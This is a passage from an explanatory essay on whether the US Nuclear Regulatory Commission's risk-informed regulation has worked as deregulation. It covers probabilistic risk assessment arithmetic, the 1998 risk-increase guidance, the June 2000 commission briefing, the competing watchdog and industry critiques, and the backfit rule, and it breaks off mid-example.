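# Whether risk-informed nuclear regulation has functioned as deregulation

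## How US nuclear rules use risk estimates

In risk-informed regulation, a safety regulator uses estimates of accident probability, alongside engineering judgment, to decide which requirements to impose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, adopted this approach as general policy in 1995. An estimate can lead the agency to remove or loosen a requirement (a relaxation) or to create or tighten one (an addition). One commenter on the draft policy saw a bias toward deregulation, while another worried about an extra layer of rules, according to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995).

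### Fixed rules, written without numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) older reactor rules are mostly deterministic, meaning that a plant must meet them whatever the estimated probability of the accident they guard against. To write one, regulators choose a set of possible accidents and consider the consequences, without calculating how likely each accident is. They assume that each one happens and that equipment fails or operators err along the way, and they require designers to include safety systems that can cope. According to the agency's *History of the NRC's Risk-Informed Regulatory Programs*, many of these rules were based on experience, test results and expert judgment rather than numerical estimates of risk.

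Regulators also insisted on defense in depth, several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a release of radioactivity. *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission fact sheet for the public, lists three physical layers: the sealed metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel with its cooling pipes, and the thick concrete and steel containment building that encloses them.

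In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Congress that public safety depended partly on reducing the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". But power reactors had too little operating history for anyone to calculate that probability. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that regulators instead made cautious assumptions and used them to set an upper bound on the harm a real accident could do.

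Nobody had measured how cautious the resulting rules were. In 1995, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described them as prescriptive and as "what was hoped to be, conservative". The qualification is fair, because a rule written without estimating probability may be far stricter than the danger warrants or may miss a danger altogether. Regulators did make some judgments about probability. For example, they left a rupture of the reactor vessel off their list of accidents because they judged it too improbable.

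### Adding up the chains of failure

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often an accident will occur. Analysts trace the chains of failures that could lead to one, estimate how often each chain will occur, and add up these frequencies.

A small example, with invented figures, shows the arithmetic. Reactor fuel needs cooling water at all times, and the systems that supply it often need electricity. If a plant loses power from the outside grid, emergency diesel generators take over. Suppose that at a plant with two generators:

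- the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years;
- when that happens, both generators fail in 0.003 of cases, or 3 in 1,000;
- when both have failed, workers do not restore power in time to save the fuel in 0.3 of cases.

The frequency of the whole chain is the product of the three figures:

0.03 × 0.003 × 0.3 = 0.000027 a year, or 2.7 in 100,000.

The middle figure is the hardest to estimate. If each generator failed one time in 50 and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 2,500, or 0.0004. The higher figure of 0.003 allows for shared causes, such as a bad batch of fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both machines. Analysts have to estimate how likely these shared causes are, as well as the failure rate of each machine.

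The example also shows how PRA goes beyond the older method. This plant would satisfy a rule that it must withstand any single failure, because one working generator is enough, but PRA also includes the chain in which both fail and the fuel is damaged. The NRC used PRA when it wrote its rule on "station blackout", the name for this kind of total loss of power, so PRA was already contributing to new requirements before 1995.

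A full PRA contains many such chains. The sum of their frequencies is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would be expected to have one such accident per century.

The containment building may keep radioactivity from damaged fuel inside the plant, so analysts also estimate the large early release frequency, the number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can leave. This is always lower than the core damage frequency. If the containment failed early and badly in one of every 20 accidents of the generator type, that type of accident would contribute 2.7 in 100,000 to core damage frequency and about 1.4 in a million to large early release frequency.

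### From the 1975 study to the 1995 policy

The NRC published the first systematic calculation of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in October 1975. It estimated the risk at two plants, one of each main American type. In a 1998 speech, *Transitioning to Risk-Informed Regulation*, then NRC chairman Jackson called the study a significant advance but acknowledged that criticism had limited its use in decisions. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Both major investigations of the accident recommended that regulators use PRA more widely.

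A frequency is of little use to a regulator who has not decided how low it should be. In 1986 the Commission, the panel that heads the NRC, answered with its safety goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity. The Commission attached two numerical objectives:

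- For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used these goals chiefly to guide its analysis of proposed rules, never as a licensing test. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the policy statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced that analysis. The more familiar benchmark is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Commission put a version of it in a trial statement in 1983, dropped it from the final goals in 1986, and approved it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention.

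In 1988 the NRC asked licensees, the companies licensed to run reactors, to study their own plants for weak points that could lead to severe accidents. By October 1998 all of them had finished the main round of studies, and Jackson reported that they had largely made the plant changes whose risk reduction seemed worth the cost. PRA therefore led to improvements, some of them without any new rule. But the Commission had concluded in April 1995 that the studies did not give a complete basis for changing the rules themselves, and it urged the industry to standardize its methods, assumptions and level of detail.

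By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already looking for rules to cut. A review group it set up in 1993 had searched the reactor regulations for ways to reduce unnecessary burdens, and had suggested greater use of risk estimates in quality assurance, inspection and testing. In its August 1995 policy statement on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the NRC called for wider use of PRA in all its work and told its staff to use it, where practical, "to reduce unnecessary conservatism associated with current regulatory requirements". The NRC added that, where appropriate, PRA should also be used "to support the proposal for additional regulatory requirements". Any such proposal had to follow the backfit rule, which limits when the NRC may impose new requirements on plants already licensed.

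In these two sentences, the Commission made reducing conservatism a general aim but tied new requirements to a rule that already restricted them. The commenter who saw a tilt toward deregulation had a point about the wording. But the Commission also said that the main benefit it expected was better safety decisions, ahead of savings for the agency and licensees. It wrote that it did not intend PRA to replace defense in depth, and it kept existing rules in force until it revised them.

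### How much added risk the NRC accepts

Relaxing a requirement often raises the estimated risk slightly, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide how large an increase to accept. Its staff put the treatment of "very small increases" to the Commission as an open policy question (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997). The agency answered in July 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). The guide applies when a licensee uses risk estimates to support a request to change its plant's licensing basis, meaning the requirements and commitments on which its license rests.

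Suppose the licensee in the example asks to test its generators less often. A generator that breaks while idle stays broken until someone tries to start it, so longer gaps between tests raise the chance that it will not start in an emergency. If the analysts raise the probability that both generators fail from 0.003 to 0.004, the estimated frequency of the chain becomes 0.03 × 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.000036 a year, an increase of 0.000009, or 9 in a million.

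The guide sorts such increases into bands, which are the same in a later revision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). All figures in the table are per reactor-year.

| NRC's treatment of the request | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Considers it, normally without asking for the plant's total | Less than 1 in a million | Less than 0.1 in a million |
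| Considers it only if the plant's total is low enough | 1 to 10 in a million, with a total below 100 in a million | 0.1 to 1 in a million, with a total below 10 in a million |
| Does not normally consider it | More than 10 in a million | More than 1 in a million |

An increase of 9 in a million can therefore be considered if the plant's total core damage frequency is below 100 in a million, the same 1 in 10,000 benchmark. If the plant's other chains add up to 50 in a million, the total after the change is 86 in a million and the request qualifies for consideration. If they add up to 80 in a million, the total is 116 in a million and it does not.

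The licensee must also pass the test for large early releases. If one in 20 of the extra accidents led to such a release, the increase would be 0.45 in a million, and the NRC could consider the request if the plant's total risk of such releases were low enough. If one in five did, the increase would be 1.8 in a million, and the request would normally fail even though its effect on core damage was acceptable.

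Small differences in the inputs can change the outcome of these calculations. If the analysts had chosen 0.0042 for the generators instead of 0.004, the increase in core damage frequency would have been 10.8 in a million, above the upper limit. The NRC recognized this, calling the edges of the bands "indicative values only" and telling its reviewers to look harder at requests that fell near them. It also acknowledged that PRA could not calculate some influences on risk, such as how well a company runs its plant.

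The guide sets out five principles, one of which is passing the numerical test. The change must also comply with current regulations, unless the licensee is explicitly requesting an exemption or a new rule. It must be consistent with defense in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, and the licensee must monitor its effects afterwards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered, at least in theory, a more lenient scheme that would have let it drop every measure not needed for the legal minimum of "adequate protection". It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry. Under the guide, the commission also considers the cumulative effect of successive changes when deciding on each request. This is a sensible precaution because ten changes like the one above would add 90 in a million.

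The guide also contains some support for adding requirements. The agency wrote that licensees should use risk analysis to find opportunities to reduce risk, and "not just to eliminate requirements the licensee sees as undesirable". But this was an expectation in a voluntary guide for requests that licensees initiate, and a company clearly has much more reason to ask for less testing than for more.

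### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The NRC calls its approach risk-informed, meaning that it considers risk estimates alongside engineering judgment, safety margins and defense in depth. The agency says it does not make risk-based decisions, which would rest on the estimate alone. Under a risk-informed approach, an NRC reviewer could refuse the generator request even if the frequencies fell within the limits, for instance because the new schedule left both generators exposed to the same undetected fault.

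In the 1995 statement, the Commission wrote of "risk-based" initiatives and decisions, and only later firmly distinguished "risk-based" from "risk-informed". The agency has formally kept to that distinction for existing reactors. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) found that overall risk measures had consistently informed the agency's decisions without becoming requirements that a plant had to meet.

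### Pressure on costs

The new guide came out as the economics of running a reactor were changing. For decades, electric utilities had been regulated businesses that did not compete for customers. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 led to competition in generating electricity, and by February 1999, 18 states had restructuring plans in place. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1999), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, cited an estimate that as many as 26 of the country's nuclear sites were vulnerable to shutdown because their production costs exceeded the projected market price of power. Jackson told a safety conference in October 1998 that cutting operating costs "clearly will be a primary objective" for licensees that kept their plants running, and that many of their efforts to reduce their burdens would need the NRC's approval.

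At one plant, GAO reported, the traditional rules required the utility to maintain and test about 635 valves and 33 pumps. The utility's risk analysis classified about 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps as low-risk, and 120 valves, 21 pumps and 25 other components as high-risk. The NRC let the utility concentrate on the high-risk group and apply the traditional requirements less often to the low-risk group, which included nearly four-fifths of the valves and pumps covered by the traditional rules.

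## The two complaints and what would count as deregulation

On 20 June 2000 the NRC's commissioners held a public meeting about a staff study of whether to use risk estimates to rewrite the technical requirements in the reactor rules, starting with hydrogen control and emergency cooling. This would go further than the 1998 guide, which dealt with requests from individual plants. Licensees could choose the new version of a rule or stay with the old one. After the staff spoke, a witness from a watchdog group and one from the industry made complaints that have changed little since (transcript in Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Briefing on Risk-Informed Part 50, Option 3*, 2000).

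### The June 2000 briefing

James Riccio of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the commissioners that his organization called the program "the deregulation of nuclear safety standards". He said that nothing newly learned about risk called for it. He argued that companies had realized they could not compete in the new electricity markets while obeying the existing rules, so the public would bear more risk and the industry less regulation. He said the NRC had already dropped about 40 percent of the "limiting conditions of operation", the license terms that make a plant cut power or shut down when certain equipment stays out of service too long. The industry was boasting to Congress about its efficiency, but Riccio told the commissioners "you guys are just regulating less" and thought the plants were no more efficient than before.

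Riccio also objected to the choice of rules. In 1993 the NRC had reviewed how much each of its regulations contributed to safety, and it found that all four of the industry's leading candidates for revision contributed substantially. After attending the staff's workshops, Riccio believed that the staff chose rules based on how much money plants could save. Chairman Richard Meserve answered that a rule's importance to safety was a reason to get it right, and that nobody was proposing repeal. Riccio said he would rather see the NRC experiment on less important rules, where a mistake would do less harm, and Meserve called that a fair point.

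Ralph Beedle, a senior vice president of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, said that no one asks a chief executive for $10 million to improve a risk model "in order to save 50 cents". When Commissioner Greta Dicus asked what he meant by the "benefit" of changing a rule, he described a financial return, and she replied that she had hoped to hear about safety too. The two witnesses therefore largely agreed about why the industry was interested.

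They disagreed about what would follow. Beedle argued that an unsafe plant is a huge financial risk to its owner, so "the last thing we want is deregulation of the safety regulations." If the analysis exposed gaps in the rules, he said, plant operators would be the first to ask to have them closed, just as they had already fixed weak points found in their own studies. Meserve said that this surprised and pleased him.

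Few plants were volunteering for the program because, Beedle said, they did not know where it would lead or what it would cost. The South Texas Project plant had won changes to its quality assurance program but had not gotten the expected benefit, because other rules still applied to the same equipment. Plants also worried that the program would add requirements. The staff's draft looked to Beedle "more like risk-basing than risk-informing", and he feared that a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, which the industry had understood as a goal for the whole fleet, would become a limit for every plant. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's research director, replied that the agency had been applying such guidelines to individual plants since 1995.

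Commissioner Edward McGaffigan remarked that both witnesses were telling the NRC to go slow. Riccio agreed, but Beedle did not. He wanted the agency to finish two rules and learn from them before taking on more.

### Rules that add no safety

McGaffigan responded to Riccio's 40 percent figure by saying the staff had judged that the dropped license conditions had "zero or close to zero" effect on safety. By that reasoning, there is no need to keep a rule that contributes nothing to safety.

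Riccio disputed that a rule could have had no safety benefit, arguing that it would never have been adopted without one. McGaffigan replied that adoption took only the votes of three commissioners, who sometimes relied on analysis that now looked suspect. Riccio said that those analyses had at least been cautious, and that the NRC had been "whittling away at the margins ever since". McGaffigan answered that removing a rule with no benefit would leave a margin of X unchanged, because "X minus zero is still X." Riccio replied, "Maybe for your one tech spec", and listed other programs for reducing the regulatory burden.

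McGaffigan's argument is sound for a rule whose benefit is zero, and Riccio had no good answer to it there. But McGaffigan needed it to cover more than that. He admitted that he was not sure how many decimal places "close to zero" meant, and the 1998 guide explicitly allows small increases in risk. Riccio pointed out that a recent revision of 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on which changes a plant may make without asking the NRC first, allowed them too. For changes that increase risk slightly, the sum is slightly less than X.

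A calculation that the benefit is zero may also be wrong, because it can cover only the failures that analysts have thought to include. A cautious fixed rule may happen to guard against others. Riccio argued that the risk models relied on the assumption that every plant had been built, run and maintained according to its design, which he no longer believed. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He said the old rules were cautious because the agency lacked information, and that it was now spending $40 million a year on research to get it.

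McGaffigan made a stronger case about whether risk-informed regulation was to blame. He said the NRC had never claimed that the first round of cuts to license conditions was risk-informed, and that the work had begun before anyone was thinking of deregulating the electricity industry. Riccio brought up Indian Point 2 in New York, where the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection of the steam generators, the heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to make steam. McGaffigan answered that the analysis behind that decision was deterministic, with "no probabilistic element to it". Regulators can also relax requirements unwisely using deterministic methods, so a relaxation counts against risk-informed regulation only if risk estimates helped to justify it.

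Riccio also said that American power reactors had suffered two core-damaging accidents in about 2,500 reactor-years, or eight times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. That record is a good reason to be wary of very small calculated frequencies. But two accidents are too few to establish a rate, and neither could have resulted from the new program, because by Riccio's own account no US reactor had melted down in the previous 20 years.

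### Fewer tests and inspections

Two months after the briefing, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group that has long followed nuclear safety, made a more specific charge. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2000) described "risk-informed regulation" as the NRC's name for letting owners cut back on tests and inspections whenever a risk study "shows" the cut is harmless. The NRC had recently allowed the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa to test certain valves, which limit releases of radioactive liquid, every ten years instead of every two. It had also let the San Onofre plant in California relax a maintenance check on the valves that keep the main steam lines from bursting.

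Lochbaum's explanation was labor costs. Plants had already shortened their refueling shutdowns from an average of 101 days in 1990 to 51 in 1998, and average output had risen from about 67 percent of capacity to 79.5 percent. In his view, the remaining savings came from doing less work, because a plant that tests less finds fewer faults, makes fewer repairs and needs fewer people.

The shorter shutdowns are ambiguous evidence. At the June briefing, Merrifield had quoted Lochbaum himself as saying that in some cases they showed better planning. Merrifield also pointed out that workers' radiation exposure and the number of emergency shutdowns had both fallen. The valve decisions are better evidence because the NRC relaxed a specific requirement, but they do not show that risk went up. Lochbaum thought the risk models were too incomplete to settle that. He compared using them to balancing a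 checkbook with some of the deposits and checks missing, when the true balance could be higher or lower than the calculated one. He argued that nobody should cut safety margins while the risk was so uncertain, and he asked the NRC to stop until plants had better models.

He also quoted a 1998 paper in which NRC staff admitted that it "may be very difficult to show" that risk-informed changes would bring a substantial increase in protection. Lochbaum took this as a concession that the program would not improve safety. The staff conceded less than that, because they were discussing the backfit rule, under which most new requirements must bring a *substantial* increase in protection. A change could make plants somewhat safer and still fall short. The passage helps explain why the NRC made the program voluntary. Riccio had told the commissioners that they had to, because their own rules would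 not have let them impose it.

By 2009 UCS was presenting its position as conditional support. Lyman (2009), in *UCS Views on Risk-Informed Regulation*, told the NRC that the group did not oppose the idea in principle. Former chairman Jackson had promised a double-edged sword that would add requirements as well as remove them, but Lyman called the result a "single-edged sword". Besides hydrogen control, his main example was the emergency cooling rule. The NRC was working to relax the rule to remove excess caution, while new evidence suggested that its limits were not cautious enough for fuel that had spent a long time in the reactor, because the fuel's metal cladding might turn brittle in an accident. The NRC's staff and its outside safety advisers both wanted to finish tightening the limits before relaxing the rest of the rule, but the Commission overruled them.

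### Slow approvals and costly models

In a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2016) complained that progress on risk-informed programs had "slowed considerably", which is hard to reconcile with Lochbaum's earlier phrase about regulators slashing rules "at a frenetic pace", if that phrase is taken literally. One program would let plants use risk estimates to extend the time allowed for repairing equipment before they must shut down. The NRC had approved a standard template for applications, but NEI said that NRC staff kept objecting to the approved program and reopening settled questions, and that a pilot application had been stuck for almost four years. NEI also said that reviewers gave too little credit to the industry's standards and peer reviews for risk models, so every application led to another long examination of the model.

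The models are expensive before any review begins. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson 2016) estimates that maintaining one at a two-reactor site costs about $1 million a year. Over five years, adding fires to the model could cost $2.2 million to $6.3 million, and adding earthquakes $2.3 million to $5.2 million. A site that used its model to test equipment less often might save up to $250,000 a year, if every avoided hour of work lowered its labor costs. That would probably cover the upkeep of the testing program, but only a quarter of the $1 million base cost of the model. Kee and Johnson concluded that owners had little reason to invest beyond the legal minimum, because a plant that obeyed the fixed rules was already very safe and still had to obey them after paying for the model.

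The industry's core complaint is that risk analysis was added to the old requirements instead of replacing them. Part 52, a newer NRC licensing route meant for standardized designs, drew on risk information. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2022), a group that promotes advanced reactors, observed that it kept many of the prescriptive, deterministic requirements written for large conventional reactors. Idaho National Laboratory used the heading "Risk is an Afterthought" on a slide about Part 52 and the older Part 50. When the NRC began drafting a third set of rules, Part 53, the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted it to be less burdensome than the other two over a plant's whole life.

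Much of this criticism comes from people who would gain from lighter regulation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has confirmed parts of it. In 2018 an NRC review of its own licensing work found cases in which staff had gone back over matters the agency had already approved, or had checked applications against redundant requirements. In *Achieving Modern Risk-Informed Regulation*, McCree (2018), the agency's top career official, told the commissioners that decades of effort had produced "incremental improvements", and that NRC staff as well as licensees thought the agency spent undue effort on matters of little importance to safety. To fix this, he wrote, "the agency must accept a greater degree of risk and uncertainty" in areas of low significance, a remedy unlikely to have reassured the watchdogs.

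Outside the industry, *Will Risk Aversion at the NRC Avert the Energy Transition?* (Danish, Stein and Libus 2024), a law article, reached a conclusion close to the industry's about new designs. Congress had told the NRC to make its licensing more risk-informed, but the article argues that the agency instead "doubled down" on eliminating even the most remote risks. It contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency's treatment of facilities that emit hazardous pollutants. The article is about the licensing of advanced reactors, though, and an agency could be strict with those while relaxing the rules for plants already running.

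The emergency cooling rule gives some idea of how slow the changes have been. In June 2000 the NRC's staff had it near the top of their list. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute was still asking for a risk-informed version in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), arguing that very large pipe breaks contribute little to a plant's total risk. Lyman was right that the Commission had put the relaxation ahead of the tightening, but the industry was still waiting for the relaxation 16 years after he complained.

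The 2025 document is also the broadest list of what the industry wants. NEI asked for more freedom to change plants without prior approval. It wanted owners to decide how to treat equipment that matters to safety but falls below the top classification, unless a performance problem appeared. It also wanted to abolish the requirement that designers of new plants account for an aircraft impact. NEI wrote that nothing in its recommendations would diminish the standards that protect the public. Not all of the recommendations depend on risk estimates. For the aircraft requirement, NEI cited airport security and the cost to designers.

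Some of the industry's allies have questioned the fixed protections more directly. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), in discussing the NRC's new duty to regulate efficiently, describes defense in depth and safety margins as layers of conservatism that often cost more than they are worth. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) instead recommended "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change", including cutting application fees and having the NRC's outside safety advisers concentrate on novel and high-risk questions.

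### Two claims of a tilted process

Both sides say that the process is lopsided, and they say it leans in opposite directions.

Riccio asked the commissioners why a cut in regulation "doesn't have to meet any standard whatsoever", while an addition must pass a cost-benefit analysis under the backfit rule. He was exaggerating, since the 1998 guide did set conditions for cuts, but it did not require showing that the savings justified the extra risk. Lyman later added that licensees will not volunteer for a risk-informed change that increases their burden. If the NRC can rarely compel an addition and licensees never ask for one, using risk estimates will mostly lead to relaxations, even if everyone involved is honest and the estimates are perfect.

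The commissioners had discussed a closely related problem in June 2000. Thomas King, who ran the NRC's risk analysis division, explained that the review of the hydrogen rule had identified several requirements to drop and one protection to add. This raised the questions of whether the staff should apply the backfit test to each change separately or to the whole package, and whether a licensee could accept the relaxations and decline the addition. Thadani also asked whether the money saved by the relaxations should count when the staff weighed the cost of the new protection. Merrifield wanted an assurance that the staff would not use the savings to "slip in some additional requirements", and King assured him that the staff would report whatever mixture the analysis produced. The meeting ended without settling whether the changes had to be treated as a package.

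The industry's evidence of a tilt comes more from practice than from law. In 2021 the NRC approved a fast track for relief on minor issues. Mauer and Anderson (2023), in *NRC Public Meeting on Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations*, pointed out for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) that the fast track's risk limits were ten times stricter than the level at which the NRC's own inspectors call a problem one of "very low safety significance". A plant could therefore be unable to use the fast track for a change that posed the same risk as an inspection finding the agency considered trivial. In its 2016 letter, NEI also accused NRC staff of treating the backfit rule as "an obstacle to be overcome". It objected when staff used qualitative arguments to support a new requirement after a sound numerical analysis had not shown a substantial gain.

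These claims are compatible. Riccio and Lyman described a legal hurdle that mainly impedes adding requirements, while NEI described delay and expense that mainly impede relaxing them. A process with both will tend to leave existing requirements in place.

The industry has been less consistent about how much weight numbers should carry. In 2000 Beedle warned against putting "a lot of faith in a calculation". By 2016 NEI was objecting to judgments that went beyond the calculation, and in 2025 it asked for clear probability thresholds for the events that a new reactor's designers must consider. All three positions could fit the principle that no plant should have to add protection unless both the numbers and engineering judgment support it. The numbers alone would then be grounds for rejecting a requirement but not for imposing one.

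### Four tests

"Deregulation" can mean several things in this dispute, and a change that counts as deregulation in one sense may not in another. For example, dropping McGaffigan's zero-benefit rule leaves fewer requirements but the same risk. The table lists four tests and the answer each side's account predicts for each.

| Test | Watchdogs' prediction | Industry's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Are there fewer requirements on balance? | Yes. Relaxations outweigh additions. | No. The old rules remain and risk analysis adds work. |
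| Is the risk to the public higher? | Yes. Less testing and thinner margins leave more faults undiscovered. | No. Plants spend their effort on what matters and fix weak points that the models reveal. |
| Is the bar lower for relaxations than for additions? | Yes. Only additions must pass a cost-benefit test. | No. Relief takes years and costs millions, while staff stretch the rules to justify additions. |
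| Do findings that call for more protection go unused? | Often. Licensees do not volunteer and the NRC can seldom compel them. | Seldom. They lead to new rules or to voluntary improvements. |

Simply counting requirements would give misleading results on the first test. Merrifield told Riccio that cutting a two-page form to one page loses nothing if the page still collects the same information. Because the program is voluntary, the NRC can also add a looser alternative while keeping the original rule for plants that prefer it. The rulebook then gets longer, even though the plants that switch have less to do. The useful measure is what plants must do, weighted by how much protection it gives.

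Estimated core damage frequency is the obvious measure of public risk, but it comes from the same models that justified the relaxations. A danger missing from the models will be missing from both the estimate and the case for the relaxations. Kee and Johnson quote the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, who warned in 2011 that probabilistic analysis can produce "a one-sided focus on those dangers that can be assigned meaningful probabilities". Records of equipment failures and near misses are therefore needed as a check. The baseline also matters, because risk may have fallen since 1995 as plants improved their equipment, while the relaxations may still have left it higher than it would otherwise have been.

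The third test needs a common unit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the NRC lets a plant drop an inspection that costs $1 million a year, and that this adds one core-damaging accident per million reactor-years. If the NRC applied the same standard in both directions, it would also require a measure that cost the same amount and removed the same risk. Riccio was asking for something like this when he told the commissioners, "I believe in equal treatment." The comparison should also include the time and money needed to get a decision, since a generous standard does little for a plant that waits four years for an answer.

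Under the fourth test, a rejected proposal does not always mean that the NRC left a risk finding unused. In *Risk-informed Decision-making for Advanced Reactors*, Uhle (2023) said on NEI's behalf that the station blackout rule significantly reduced the remaining risk, while filtered vents, which would clean the gas released from a containment building in an accident, would not have reduced it enough. If those estimates were right, the NRC used its risk findings properly both times. In *Use of Risk Insights to Enhance Safety, Flexibility & Efficiency*, Uhle (2025) gave further evidence that risk estimates add protection, listing the blackout rule, a rule on reactors that fail to shut down when they should, and the requirements that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The first two were already in force when Riccio and Beedle testified, and the third came only after an actual disaster.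 The harder cases are those in which risk estimates supported more protection but the NRC settled for voluntary measures, as Lyman says happened with hydrogen control.

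## The legal tests for adding and for removing requirements

The NRC must pass one legal test to add a requirement and another to remove one. Because the tests compare different things, the agency can allow an increase in risk that it would then struggle to reverse.

### The backfit rule, step by step

A backfit is a change to a licensed plant, or to the procedures or organization needed to run it, that the NRC imposes through a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The text in force in July 2026 appears in the eCFR's *Backfitting*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations. Under it, the NRC starts by asking whether the change falls under one of three exceptions:

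- Compliance: the plant needs the change to conform to its license, to NRC rules or orders, or to the licensee's own written commitments.
- Adequate protection: the plant needs the change to reach the legal minimum of safety.
- Redefinition: the NRC is defining or redefining what that minimum is.

If an exception applies, the staff must write down their reasons but need not justify the cost. The NRC must impose any change that is necessary for adequate protection. Cost can then affect only the choice between ways of reaching the same level of safety, and the licensee ordinarily makes that choice.

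For any other backfit, the NRC must find that it would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of the public or of national security. It must then find that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs to the plant, including the cost of downtime. A measure that would make plants only slightly safer therefore normally fails, even if it costs almost nothing.

The exceptions are narrower in practice than they look. Adequate protection has no numerical definition, and the NRC judges it case by case. Thadani, the agency's research director, told the commissioners in June 2000 that it "basically means substantial compliance with existing regulations", according to the NRC's transcript. On that view, a regulator who finds a danger that the regulations do not cover can make little use of the exceptions, because a plant that complies already provides adequate protection.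 The NRC can redefine adequate protection, but it then has to declare that the level of safety it used to accept is no longer enough.

### The lawsuits of the 1980s

The rule grew out of the years after Three Mile Island, when the NRC ordered so many changes at operating plants that licensees complained of conflicting and poorly justified demands. The Commission adopted a cost-benefit version in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) sued.

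In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the rule. The judges held that the Atomic Energy Act did not let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required, and that the rule's wording left room for it to do so. They also held that the agency could consider cost when requiring more than adequate protection. The NRC reissued the rule in June 1988 with language that kept cost out of decisions about adequate protection. UCS sued again and lost in 1989.

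UCS had won a minimum level of safety that regulators could not lower because of cost, and the industry had kept a cost test for any requirement above that minimum. Most proposals from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) fall above the minimum because they concern plants that already comply with the rules.

### How large an increase is substantial

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2004 guidelines for analyzing proposed rules define "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree". They translate this definition into a numerical screen for requirements meant to prevent core damage at a whole class of plants. The table compares that screen with the limits in the 1998 guide on licensees' requests to relax requirements. It shows changes in estimated core damage frequency per reactor-year.

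| Size of the change | NRC proposal that would lower risk by this much | Licensee request that would raise risk by this much |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 in a million | Staff analyze it as a high priority | NRC does not normally consider it |
| 10 to 100 in a million | A division director decides whether to go on | NRC does not normally consider it |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Staff normally drop it | NRC considers it if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
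| Less than 1 in a million | Staff normally drop it | NRC considers it, normally without asking for the total |

The NRC could approve the less frequent generator tests in the earlier example, which raised core damage frequency by 9 in a million. Suppose many similar plants obtained the same change and the NRC later wanted to restore the original test schedule. A rule restoring it would lower core damage frequency by the same amount at each plant, but the staff would normally stop work on the rule before comparing its benefits with its costs.

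There are exceptions to the screen. An office director can let a proposal continue on strong engineering or qualitative grounds, and accidents likely to defeat the containment early get further attention even when the gain is below 10 in a million. If the less frequent tests turned out to breach a license condition, the compliance exception would apply. Still, the staff has the burden of showing that a safety problem exists and that the new requirement would deal with it effectively.

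The NRC used the screen to avoid long analyses of proposals that would eventually fail. It chose 10 in a million partly so that gaps in the models and differences between plants would not rule out problems that deserved attention. But uncertainty about small changes is equally a reason for caution about allowing risk increases of the same size, and the NRC set a different threshold for those.

The guidelines also weaken the Nuclear Energy Institute's (NEI's) 2016 complaint about qualitative arguments, because the 2004 text expressly allows such arguments, along with appeals to international standards and widespread industry practice. NEI could still fairly say that the staff used this latitude badly.

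### A price for radiation dose

If a proposal passes the screen, the staff do a cost-benefit analysis, in which they put a dollar value on the radiation dose the proposal would prevent. They measure that dose in person-rem. One person-rem is one rem of dose to one person, so if 1,000 people each receive a hundredth of a rem, the total is 10 person-rem.

The NRC (2022) values each person-rem avoided at $5,200. It multiplied $9.0 million, its estimate of the value of preventing one death, by the estimated risk of fatal cancer from one person-rem, 5.8 in 10,000, and rounded the result. In 1995, the NRC had set the figure at $2,000, based on $3 million per death and a cancer risk of 7.3 in 10,000. The figure rose because the agency tripled the value it places on preventing a death, even though its estimate of the cancer risk fell by about a fifth.

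Suppose the NRC wants to make the plant in the example install a third generator. The plant figures are again invented:

- the new generator lowers the frequency of the blackout accident from 27 to 7 in a million a year, a reduction of 20 in a million;
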